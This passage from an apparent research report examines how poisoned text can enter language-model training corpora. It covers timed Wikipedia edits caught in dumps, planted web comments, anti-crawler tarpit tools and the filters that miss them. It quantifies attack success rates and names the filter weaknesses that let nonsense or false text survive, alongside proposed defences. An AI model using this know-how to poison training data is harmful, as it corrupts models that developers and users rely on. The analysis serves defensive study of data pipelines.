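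Corpus builders mostly get Wikipedia's text from dumps, complete copies of the encyclopedia that its nonprofit operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes on a regular schedule. A dump preserves each article as it stood when the copying software reached it. Suppose someone adds a false sentence at noon, the software copies the article at 12:03, and an editor removes the sentence at 12:05. The sentence stays in that dump permanently, even though it was on the site for only five minutes. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, because the edit is copied before moderators remove it.

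Someone can time an edit to enter a Wikipedia dump because they can predict when the software will copy the article. At the time of the study, copying English Wikipedia took nearly a day, but the software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. Using public records of earlier dumps, the researchers could predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes in most cases.

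A planted edit ends up in the dump only if it meets two conditions:

P(in the dump) = P(made before the copy) × P(still there at the copy, if made before it)

An earlier edit is less likely to miss the copy, but it gives editors more time to notice it. The researchers knew only a window of time in which each article was copied, so they counted an edit as a success only if it was made before that window began and would still have been there when it ended. Using past records, and without editing Wikipedia, they calculated that edits to 6.5% of English articles would have succeeded.

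The 6.5% figure is the average chance of success for one well-timed edit per article, so an attacker would have had to edit every article to succeed with 6.5% of them. English Wikipedia has about 6.6 million articles in the *FineWiki* count. On 15 March 2026 it received about 174,000 edits of every kind, according to a query by a Wikimedia developer, xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*. Editing every article in a day would have taken 38 times as many edits.

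Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the real share would be well below their estimate of 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans addresses that attackers use. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and they note that earlier poisoning experiments needed far less than 6.5% of the data. At a 6.5% success rate, planting text in even 0.01% of English articles, or about 660, would take about 10,000 edits in a day. Administrators would surely notice that many, so targeting a handful of articles is much more realistic.

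The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other Wikipedias and estimated that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated chances ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the copying times are easier to predict. Multilingual corpora also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. The same limits on editing apply to these Wikipedias. Their figures are also rougher, because the researchers identified reversions by searching edit comments for words like "undo" in languages whose editing communities they did not know.

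### Random order and delayed release

One of two changes that Carlini and colleagues proposed to the dumps was for Wikimedia to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole copying period to be sure it was copied. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being present when its article was copied. This assumes that the attacker does not restore the text after each reversion.

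Wikimedia could also hold each dump before releasing it and apply any corrections trusted editors make during the delay. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the share that survives from 50% to 10%. This would be the better remedy because it works even when the attacker guesses the time correctly. Neither change would catch a false statement that looks right to editors.

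Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The foundation does not appear to have announced adopting either remedy, and its changes to the dumps since then had other purposes.

### How Wikipedia's text reaches corpora now

Wikimedia released dumps twice a month until January 2026, when it cut them to one a month and began publishing a second set of files from a new system alongside the old ones (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Wikimedia's developers recommended the new files as more stable. By August 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marked the old text dumps as deprecated, meaning people should stop relying on them.

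The old Wikipedia dumps have not disappeared, though. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a plan, still in progress in March 2026, to switch off the old export. One of the old files contains the current text of all articles without their histories, and a developer told worried users in early 2026 that there was no plan to remove it. Anyone who builds a corpus from that file is presumably still using the process that Carlini and colleagues studied, but with half as many dumps a year.

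Wikimedia now keeps the latest version of every page on all its wikis in an internal table, which it updates once a day, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* explains. The new export reads from this table instead of going through the live pages one by one, so the old way of predicting copying times may no longer work. But a daily update also takes whatever text is current when it runs, including an edit that someone will revert an hour later. Unless Wikimedia removes such edits at a later step, the weakness remains in a different form. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 measurement on the new system.

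A third source is Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service for companies that reuse its content in bulk. It has announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*, its snapshots start updating at a fixed time each day, so their timing is not randomised either. Customers with free accounts get a new snapshot each month.

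*wikimedia_filtered*, the Wikipedia part of an openly licensed collection called the Common Pile, uses the official dumps of March 2025 and keeps only the latest version of each page. Penedo built *FineWiki* from Wikimedia Enterprise's snapshots of August 2025. Each corpus therefore has only one version of each article, and a bad edit that was live when that version was copied stays in the corpus even if someone corrected it on Wikipedia the next day.

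Wikimedia Enterprise snapshots now include more information about how far to trust each article, such as the number of editors watching the page and a "revert risk" score, which is a model's estimate of the chance that editors will undo the latest revision. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* shows a revision with a score of 74% and suggests that cautious customers wait for the next one. A corpus builder could leave out high-scoring revisions, but has to choose to do so. Penedo's filters for *FineWiki* dealt with language, writing system and very short pages, and his description doesn't mention using the score.

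*FineWiki* includes the revision number of each article it copied, as does the dataset of English and French articles that Wikimedia Enterprise updated in May 2026. With these numbers, a developer could create a version of delayed release with little effort by waiting a few days after downloading, looking up which revisions editors have since reverted, and dropping or replacing them. However, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, most corpus builders convert a dump into plain text with their own scripts and lose this kind of information.

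Slow reversions are also a problem. In the query of May 2026, xcollazo counted every revision on any Wikimedia wiki that a later edit had undone by restoring an earlier version exactly. Of these, 55% had been undone within 48 hours, and 13% had lasted more than a year. About 35% were undone in a later calendar month than the one in which they were made, so most of them were probably live when a month ended and could have entered a monthly dump even if nobody had timed them to. These figures don't measure vandalism, because they include harmless changes and cover dictionaries and other projects with quite different patterns. Wikimedia Enterprise also warns its customers, in *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized*, that how long bad text lasts varies a great deal between language editions.

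Besides the dumps, Wikipedia text can enter training data through Common Crawl, whose crawler fetches Wikipedia's pages directly and copies whatever is on them when it visits.

### Edits that stay

Making an edit that other editors will keep is a better option than timing one for a seeder who wants Wikipedia's readers and future models to learn something true. A reverted edit can be in one dump and absent from the next. If a developer is equally likely to use any of a year's twelve monthly dumps, a timed edit with a 6.5% chance of entering one of them has about a 0.5% chance (0.065/12) of reaching that developer. A sentence that stays in the article all year will be in whichever dump the developer uses.

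An edit has to meet Wikipedia's content rules to stay. It needs a reliable published source, neutral wording, and a subject important enough to belong in the article. A company can add its correct founding date under these rules, but not a claim to be the best supplier. Wikipedia also does not publish original arguments, so an essayist's argument can be reported there only after independent sources have discussed it.

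The Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use require anyone paid to edit to disclose who is paying them, who the client is and any other relevant affiliation. They can do this on their user page, on the article's discussion page or in the edit summary. English Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline also asks paid editors to propose changes on the discussion page instead of editing the article themselves, and to let an unconnected editor decide. The guideline also applies to unpaid authors who add mentions of their own books, although the payment rule does not. Administrators can block people who conceal paid work, and other editors often remove what they wrote.

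Wikipedia keeps new articles out of search engines until an experienced editor has reviewed them or 90 days have passed, and Wikimedia Enterprise marks them so that its customers can leave them out too. Until then, a chatbot that relies on search is unlikely to find a new article, though a Wikipedia dump may already contain it.

*FineWiki* omits most lists of references and external links, so even if an edit is permanent, a model trained on this dataset would see the seeder's sentence but not the citation to the page it came from.

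## Comment sections on other people's sites

Comment sections are spread over a huge number of sites with very different levels of supervision, whereas Wikipedia is a single site whose editors undo half of all bad edits within minutes. A comment also doesn't need its own domain, because it appears on a page that crawlers may already have found and benefits from any links to the site. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in a comment would end up in a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, is the clearest published example of how the chances at each stage multiply.

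In their notation, the inclusion probability is

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text, and P(captured) includes the conversion to plain text. Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the stages are related.

### From 100,000 pages to 134

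The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from the December 2025 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2025-51. They planted comments in stored copies of these pages, using questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the copies with the tools used to make Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models.

The table applies their percentages to 100,000 crawled pages:

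| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The whole product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for the separate stages multiply to 0.13%.)

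The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page it is on. Rewording the planted text over several rounds did not significantly improve its survival. The English filter's pass rate of 40.4% is also very close to the share of English in a recent crawl, about 41%, which suggests that most of the pages it removed were in other languages and were removed for that reason.

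### What the 0.13% measures

The 0.13% figure is a share of all the sampled pages, including the 96.6% where the researchers found no comments. It assumes that someone plants a comment on every page that has comments. The whole snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), so a seeder would have to comment on about 73 million pages, of which about 2.9 million would survive. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for this route than to a forecast of what any seeder would achieve.

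The first factor doesn't apply to a comment that is already on a crawled page, so the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. On an English page it would be closer to 10%, if the other rates are the same for English pages as for the rest.

Confusing the two figures makes a poisoning campaign look larger than it would have to be. In earlier experiments by other researchers, about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. Graf and colleagues divide 250 by the inclusion probability and conclude that an attacker would have to poison between 100,000 and 1 million pages. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages at random, but only a little over 6,000 of them would have comments. Even this smaller number rests on the far too generous assumption that every site accepts the comment and leaves it up.

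The 3.4% figure is uncertain. In a separate count of 100 of the snapshot's 100,000 files, Graf and colleagues found commenting systems on 372,883 pages. An average file holds about 21,600 pages, so roughly 17% of the pages in those files had a commenting system, five times the share in the main sample. The most likely explanation is that the larger count includes pages with a comment form but no comments yet. About 84,000 of the pages with commenting systems, or 3.9% of all pages in the files, let people post without an account. So 3.4% may be about right for someone who won't register anywhere, but too low for someone who will.

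### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues compare their estimate with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. They conclude that comments could affect more data than Wikipedia supplies. That may be true, but the two percentages have different denominators.

The 0.13% is a share of raw pages before any filtering, while the 0.067% for Wikipedia is a share of a much later, filtered pool. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and reduced them to 9.7 billion by filtering and removing duplicates. Adding papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.97 billion documents. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 6.67 million of these, which gives the 0.067%. Their share was about 0.11% in the smaller mix that the institute used for training.

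A fair comparison should use the share of surviving documents that would carry a planted comment, and the *Olmo 3* figures give a rough estimate. The rule-based and English filters kept 15.4% of raw web documents, and the final mix used about a third of the web documents in the pool. Ignoring duplicate removal, about 5% of web pages survive. If 0.13% of raw pages survive with a planted comment, they make up 0.13/5, or between 2% and 3%, of the surviving pages.

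On equal terms, then, comments would exceed Wikipedia's share by much more than the paper claims, but only if someone had commented on every available page. A campaign that reached one in a hundred of those pages would still need about 730,000 comments for a single snapshot, and it would affect about 0.03% of the surviving web pages, well below Wikipedia's share.

Counting documents also overstates how much text planted comments add. A planted comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens long, while the average web document in the pool has about 840, so most of the text on an affected page would still be the site owner's.

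### Why advertisements fail

The words of automated advertisements don't reach the extracted text because Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts. When someone opens a page, a script runs an auction for each advertising slot and loads the winning advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million of these slots on 330,567 pages from the same snapshot. About 93% were empty placeholders, most of the others were too unclear to classify, and 0.15% held image banners with no readable text. The researchers found no text advertisements.

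A crawler that runs JavaScript does hardly any better. The researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser and waited for the ad slots to fill. About 76% of the slots held an iframe, a separate web page embedded in the first, and the browser's security rules keep its contents out of the main page's text. Another 5.6% had text in the main page, but none of it came from advertisers. About two-thirds was links that Google generates when no ad fills a slot, and the rest was stray code.

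P(captured) is therefore effectively zero for these advertisements. Common Crawl would also miss comments loaded with JavaScript, but the researchers found that servers usually send comments as part of the page's HTML.

They left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner chooses or approves. A sponsored article can be ordinary text in the page, so nothing in this analysis suggests that extraction would remove it. The Llama model that DFRLab tested had learned a company's contact details from a paid press release.

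### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody has measured how many planted comments would get past spam controls on live sites. Graf and colleagues could see from the HTML that a page had comments, but not whether the server would have rejected an automated one, so they acknowledge that their estimate may be too high. Moderators can also delete a comment before the crawler arrives. If, for example, one comment in ten were accepted and still there when the crawler came, the 4% chance would fall to 0.4%, and the overall figure to 0.013%. This unmeasured factor could easily be the smallest in the formula.

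The sample also consisted entirely of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so a new comment on one of them can enter the archive only if the crawler fetches the page again. Common Crawl had already visited about 64% of the addresses in the December snapshot, and the other 783 million were new. Since CCBot revisits changing pages more often, a comment on a busy discussion is probably more likely to be archived than one on a blog post that hasn't changed for years.

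Removing duplicates had no effect on survival in the test, but the test used a sample from one snapshot, which contains few of the repeats that appear when a developer combines a hundred snapshots. Three-quarters of the web documents that reached the duplicate-removal step for Dolma 3 were exact or near copies.

The estimate also depends on one set of tools, and other developers' choices could change it in either direction. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl by type of page and found that comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of it. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu, a quality classifier trained to favour educational pages, cut that share to 4.4%, while filtering with the classifier from DCLM, another open project, raised it to 12.4%. Dolma 3's classifier follows the DCLM design, so Graf and colleagues probably tested a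 pipeline that keeps a relatively large share of comments. The comparison is imprecise, though, because Wettig and colleagues classified each page by its main content, so a news article with a few comments below it would count as news.

Text extraction varies just as much. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same crawled pages through three common extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters, only 39% passed with more than one program. A comment that one developer's pipeline drops could therefore survive in another's, and a developer who pools the output of several extractors would give it more than one chance of being included. The leading AI companies don't publish their pipelines, so outsiders can't tell whether their figures would be higher or lower.

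### Removing comments, or trusting them less

Developers could strip comments before any other processing of the page, or filter them separately from the main text, and existing software partly supports this. According to Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the extractor in the study has an option to treat comment sections as main content, and can also discard navigation menus, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. Trafilatura's *Python usage*, the guide to another widely used extractor, describes a similar option for the comments below an article. The 71.9% therefore depends partly on settings that developers can change.

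Removing every comment would also throw away a lot of honest writing, including corrections and answers to readers' questions. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Both measures would still affect honest writing, because small blogs with open comments would get less weight even if nobody had abused them, and ordinary new comments in active discussions would be treated as riskier. The comparison also needs an earlier copy of the page, which Common Crawl often doesn't have.

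Site owners can reduce P(injectable) by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation software that flags repetitive comments. They have their own reasons to do so, since their readers see the spam long before any model is trained on it. Such changes would probably be most effective in WordPress, the publishing software that runs about 85% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found commenting systems. Stricter default settings there would protect many sites whose owners have never thought about training data.

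## Text extraction and rule-based filters

Essays and planted comments have to get through text extraction, language identification and simple rules about length, punctuation and repetition. These steps remove most of the web. In the pipeline behind *Olmo 3*, the length rules removed about 40% of the pages, and rules about symbols removed another 22%.

### From HTML to plain text

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot as both raw HTML and plain text. The plain-text version drops the HTML tags but keeps nearly everything a visitor could read, including menus and copyright notices. C4, a corpus that Google researchers released in 2019, started from the plain text. Later projects mostly run an extractor on the HTML instead.

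*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, compared Common Crawl's extracted text with the output of Trafilatura and Resiliparse on about 900,000 pages. Common Crawl's text was at least twice as long as either tool's output, and much of the excess was clutter. Resiliparse kept about 10% more text than Trafilatura and ran about eight times as fast.

Resiliparse applies simple rules to HTML tags and patterns in the code. Trafilatura uses more elaborate rules and can fall back on other extractors. In the tests that *WCXB* (2026) describes, Resiliparse recovered 74.5% of the passages it should have kept but let through 22.8% of the clutter. Trafilatura recovered 69.5% and let through 6.6%.

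Extraction damages tables most. Li and colleagues found that Resiliparse sometimes merges columns, Trafilatura can lose the contents of cells, and jusText, a third extractor, usually deletes tables. When they trained models partly on pages with tables and tested them on questions about tables, the models scored 11.9% with Resiliparse, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. The choice of extractor can also affect a whole site. On about 27% of the domains they examined, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the pages that survived filtering.

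### Language identification

Most open pipelines use fastText, a small, fast classifier, to identify languages. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the version in common use was trained on Wikipedia, recognizes 176 languages, and works from short sequences of characters. FineWeb, a large open corpus from the company Hugging Face, keeps a page if it scores at least 0.65 for English. C4 used a different program and required a score of 0.99. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus built from the documents that scored below FineWeb's threshold.

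A language identifier scores the whole page, so a page in two languages can fail even if its English is perfect. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to study whose writing the filters remove. When the lowest-scoring pages under one language identifier were discarded, pages associated with Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained another language. In others, the software mistook English for another language because of the names of people, places or products.

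### The C4, Gopher and FineWeb rules

Three published sets of rules recur in open pipelines. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) set out the rules for C4. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) set out the rules for Gopher, an early large model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) combined most of the C4 and Gopher rules and added three new ones.

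Suppose a home baker's page looks like this after extraction:

```
Soda bread
My grandmother baked this bread every Saturday and never weighed the flour.
450 g plain flour
1 teaspoon baking soda
1 teaspoon salt
400 ml buttermilk
Heat the oven to 200 degrees
Mix the flour with the soda and salt
Stir in the buttermilk
Shape into a round loaf
Bake for 40 minutes
Cool on a wire rack
```

The table shows how it does under the main rules.

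| Rule set | Requirement | The recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 50 to 100,000 words | 60 | Pass |
| Gopher | Average word length of 3 to 10 characters | 4.2 | Pass |
| Gopher | At least 80% of words contain a letter | 90% | Pass |
| Gopher | At least two of eight common words, such as "the" and "with" | 4 | Pass |
| Gopher | No more than 30% of lines are duplicates | 0% | Pass |
| C4 | At least five sentences, after dropping lines without final punctuation | 1 | Fail |
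| FineWeb | More than 12% of lines end with punctuation | 8% | Fail |
| FineWeb | Less than 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | 83% | Fail |
| FineWeb | Less than 10% of characters are in duplicated lines | 0% | Pass |

The recipe is correct, but it fails two of the three rule sets because it is written as a list. The same instructions in ordinary paragraphs would pass. The rules don't check whether the quantities are right, so a mistake such as 450 kg of flour would not change any result in the table.

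Gopher's other rules remove pages with many hash signs or ellipses, pages made almost entirely of bullet points, and pages that repeat the same phrases. C4 removes any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied filters one at a time to a sample of Common Crawl, and Gopher's repetition rules left only 45.3% of the tokens.

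Penedo and colleagues chose their thresholds by experiment. They compared more than 50 statistics across a better and a worse version of one old crawl, picked cut-offs where the two differed, and trained small models on the filtered results. They kept the three of 16 candidate rules that most improved the models' test scores. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens. They left out C4's rule about final punctuation because it alone would have removed around 30%.

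### Anti-AI tools in Common Crawl

Zhang and colleagues tested these filters on deliberately bad text from three tools that people use against AI crawlers. Website owners can send crawlers to Poison Fountain, which produces new text or code for every request. Most of its text resembles technical documentation. The other two, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are crawler tarpits, which generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. Nepenthes picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in a sample text, so its phrases sound normal but its paragraphs make no sense. Iocaine's pages contain little besides titles, strings of words and links.

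The maze works as intended on a crawler with no crawl limits. In a local test, a crawl of an ordinary site finished after 395 requests, while a crawl of Iocaine still had 5,053 addresses in its queue when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

Three annotators read 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output and found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. One fluent news item described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. In one code sample, the two branches of a condition were swapped.

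From Reddit discussions, the researchers identified eight public addresses that were supposed to serve this kind of output. They then checked what Common Crawl had stored from each address in its six snapshots from January to June 2026. Three of the eight had tool output in the archive:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
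| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit served a small pool of pages under many addresses, so duplicate removal would discard most of its captures. The tools' developers run all three of these sites. Of the other five addresses, one blocked AI crawlers, one displayed its text only in a browser, one returned only rate-limit messages, and one served ordinary blog posts. The fifth was an independent installation of Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The study therefore doesn't show that volunteers who install Poison Fountain on their own sites are getting its output into the archive.

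The researchers also found 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but left them out of the total because no Reddit post had mentioned the sites. Even with these documents, the total is under 5,000 in an archive that adds about two billion pages a month.

When the researchers looked, FineWeb covered crawls up to June 2025, so it could have included only one of the three sources, Nepenthes. They searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two 2025 snapshots. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those snapshots, and one of them was in FineWeb, with a time stamp that matches the capture to the second. The page includes the words "Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it 0.985 for English.

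### What the pipelines kept

One page out of 36 is close to what the researchers' own tests predicted. They rebuilt four public pipelines and ran several kinds of documents through them, about 2,000 of most kinds, including real pages for comparison. The table gives the share of each kind that got through the three text pipelines.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
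| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text did much worse than ordinary English pages under FineWeb and about as well under C4. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Poison Fountain's text seems to do better than the ordinary web under both filters when pages in all languages are counted, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English. The DCLM figures are too low to compare, since 0.1% of the 968 Poison Fountain texts is a single document.

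FineWeb's better result comes from a rule about characters, not from detecting errors in the text. Gopher's requirement that 80% of words contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. The rule also removes genuine documentation, which contains many numbers and symbols. FineWeb kept 0.3% of genuine documentation from seven open-source projects and 1.6% of the Poison Fountain texts that imitated documentation.

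The fourth pipeline, StarCoder2, prepares source code for training. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Of the audited samples, 66.5% were defective before filtering, as were 65.2% of those the pipeline kept. Almost all of the code was syntactically valid, and the pipeline doesn't check what a program does. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, not web pages, so the result matters only if someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to a repository.

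Quality classifiers did no better at spotting errors. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb documents. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. It even scored 89.7% of Iocaine's output above the threshold, although earlier filters in the full pipeline removed all of that output.

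Zhang and colleagues also tested three poisoning attacks from earlier research, each known to change a model's behaviour. The survival rates of poisoned documents and their clean originals differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The researchers did not train any models on the output of the three tools, so they did not measure how much harm it would do. They also did not test any company's private pipeline.

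### Why the blogger's tarpit passed

Archived pages from the blogger's tarpit passed the filters far more often than those from Nepenthes, with 69.1% passing FineWeb's filters and 63.6% passing C4's. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the layout of the blogger's pages, filled them with nonsense generated from nineteenth-century scientific prose, and changed one property at a time.

| Version of the page | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
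|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt layout, unchanged | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Sixty links instead of five | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

The six versions are equally meaningless, but their survival rates under FineWeb range from 0% to 91.9%. Extra symbols and missing common words make no difference under C4, because it doesn't use the Gopher rules. Extra links make no difference under FineWeb, because Trafilatura discards the list of links as navigation, but C4's full-page render keeps it. C4 rejected about half of even the unchanged pages, because the source text is by Charles Darwin and its discussion of sexual selection contains words on the obscenity list.

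Because of these differences, filters remove only some of the tools' output, which helps to explain a disagreement on Reddit. In 11 of the threads that the researchers read, users asserted that the output gets past filters, while in 16 they expected filters to remove it.

### Honest text that the rules remove

These rules are unlikely to remove an essay in ordinary paragraphs, but they remove many pages of other kinds of honest writing. Lucy and colleagues found that Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from fashion websites and 19% from legal ones. The rules removed 38% of illustrators' pages and 16% of counsellors', probably because an illustrator's site consists largely of pictures with short captions. They removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

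Technical writing loses the most text to rule-based filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied the standard Gopher thresholds to the science, mathematics and code pages that its developers had selected for training, and found that the rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of machine-written websites, stopped rejecting pages for having too many lines without punctuation, because menus and footers were causing the rule to discard valid text.

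Some developers now treat technical pages separately. Beam's developers sort pages by subject before filtering, and the pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) lets pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules and go straight to a trained model. Skipping the rules keeps a lot of good documentation, but it would probably also let in more of Poison Fountain's imitations, because the letter rule was almost the only thing that stopped them and a classifier like DCLM's tends to score them highly.

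Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. In their experiments, models with at least 330 million weights eventually learned more from an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than from any of five filtered versions. They estimate that unfiltered text could also become the better choice for a 240-trillion-token collection at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Their models coped well with random strings and shuffled words, which a model can learn to recognise as junk. They acknowledge that false text written to look like good text could still do harm, though they did not find much of it in Common Crawl.

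## Learned quality classifiers and the writing they favour

After applying rule-based filters, most open pipelines use a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores each remaining page. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that model-based filtering removed around 90% of the data from two widely used corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The rules mostly check layout, such as line length and punctuation, while a classifier responds to wording and subject, so an essayist's style starts to matter at this stage.

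### How developers build a classifier

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

1. The developer chooses documents to serve as examples of good text, and takes an equally large random sample of ordinary web pages.
2. Software converts each document into a list of numbers. FastText, which many pipelines also use to identify languages, averages numbers it has learned for the document's words and pairs of words.
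3. A small model learns to tell the good examples from the ordinary pages.
4. The model gives every page in the crawl a score from 0 to 1, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores.

The score depends on both sets of examples. For a perfectly trained classifier, it would be

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how common pages like x are among the good examples, and p_web(x) is how common they are in the ordinary sample. Suppose answers to questions make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, while news reports make up 4% of the good examples and 8% of the web. An answer scores 2/2.1, or 0.95. A news report scores 4/12, or 0.33, even though the good examples include twice as many news reports as answers.

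A well-written article can score badly because the web already has plenty of articles like it. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found this pattern in a classifier built to DCLM's design. Many pages with scores of zero were well formed and informative, and the researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to treat the news format as a sign of low quality. They looked only at outliers, so they can't say how often this happens.

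### What each project counts as good text

The main published designs differ mostly in their examples of good text and in how much they keep.

| Corpus or model | Source of the good examples | What the developers keep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books and web pages shared on Reddit | A random selection that favours high scores |
| DCLM | Chatbot-style answers and popular explanations from Reddit | The top 10% of documents |
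| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3's ratings of pages for teaching value | Scores of 3 or more out of 5, about 9% of tokens |
| Nemotron-CC | Two sets of ratings for teaching value, plus DCLM's classifier | No single cut-off; five grades |
| Dolma 3 | DCLM's examples plus chatbot conversations | The higher-scoring pages within each of 24 topics |
| Beam | A language model's verdicts on which pages to keep | The top 45% of English web tokens |

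GPT-3's 2020 filter favoured text that resembled edited reference works and books. The DCLM researchers tried a similar mix of training examples, then a less conventional one of roughly 400,000 documents. Half of these were random web pages. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-generated instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts in r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that little of this material resembles an encyclopedia or a book.

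The new examples worked better. *DataComp-LM* compares models with about 7 billion weights on 22 tests, scored so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. The model trained on pages that resembled instructions and explanations scored 41.0. When the good examples used to select pages were instead the approximate GPT-3 mix or Wikipedia alone, the models scored 37.5 and 35.7 respectively. In a separate comparison of smaller models, the one trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 for the one trained without that selection. Links may help a page get into a crawl, but this evidence suggests they are a poor guide to its value as training text.

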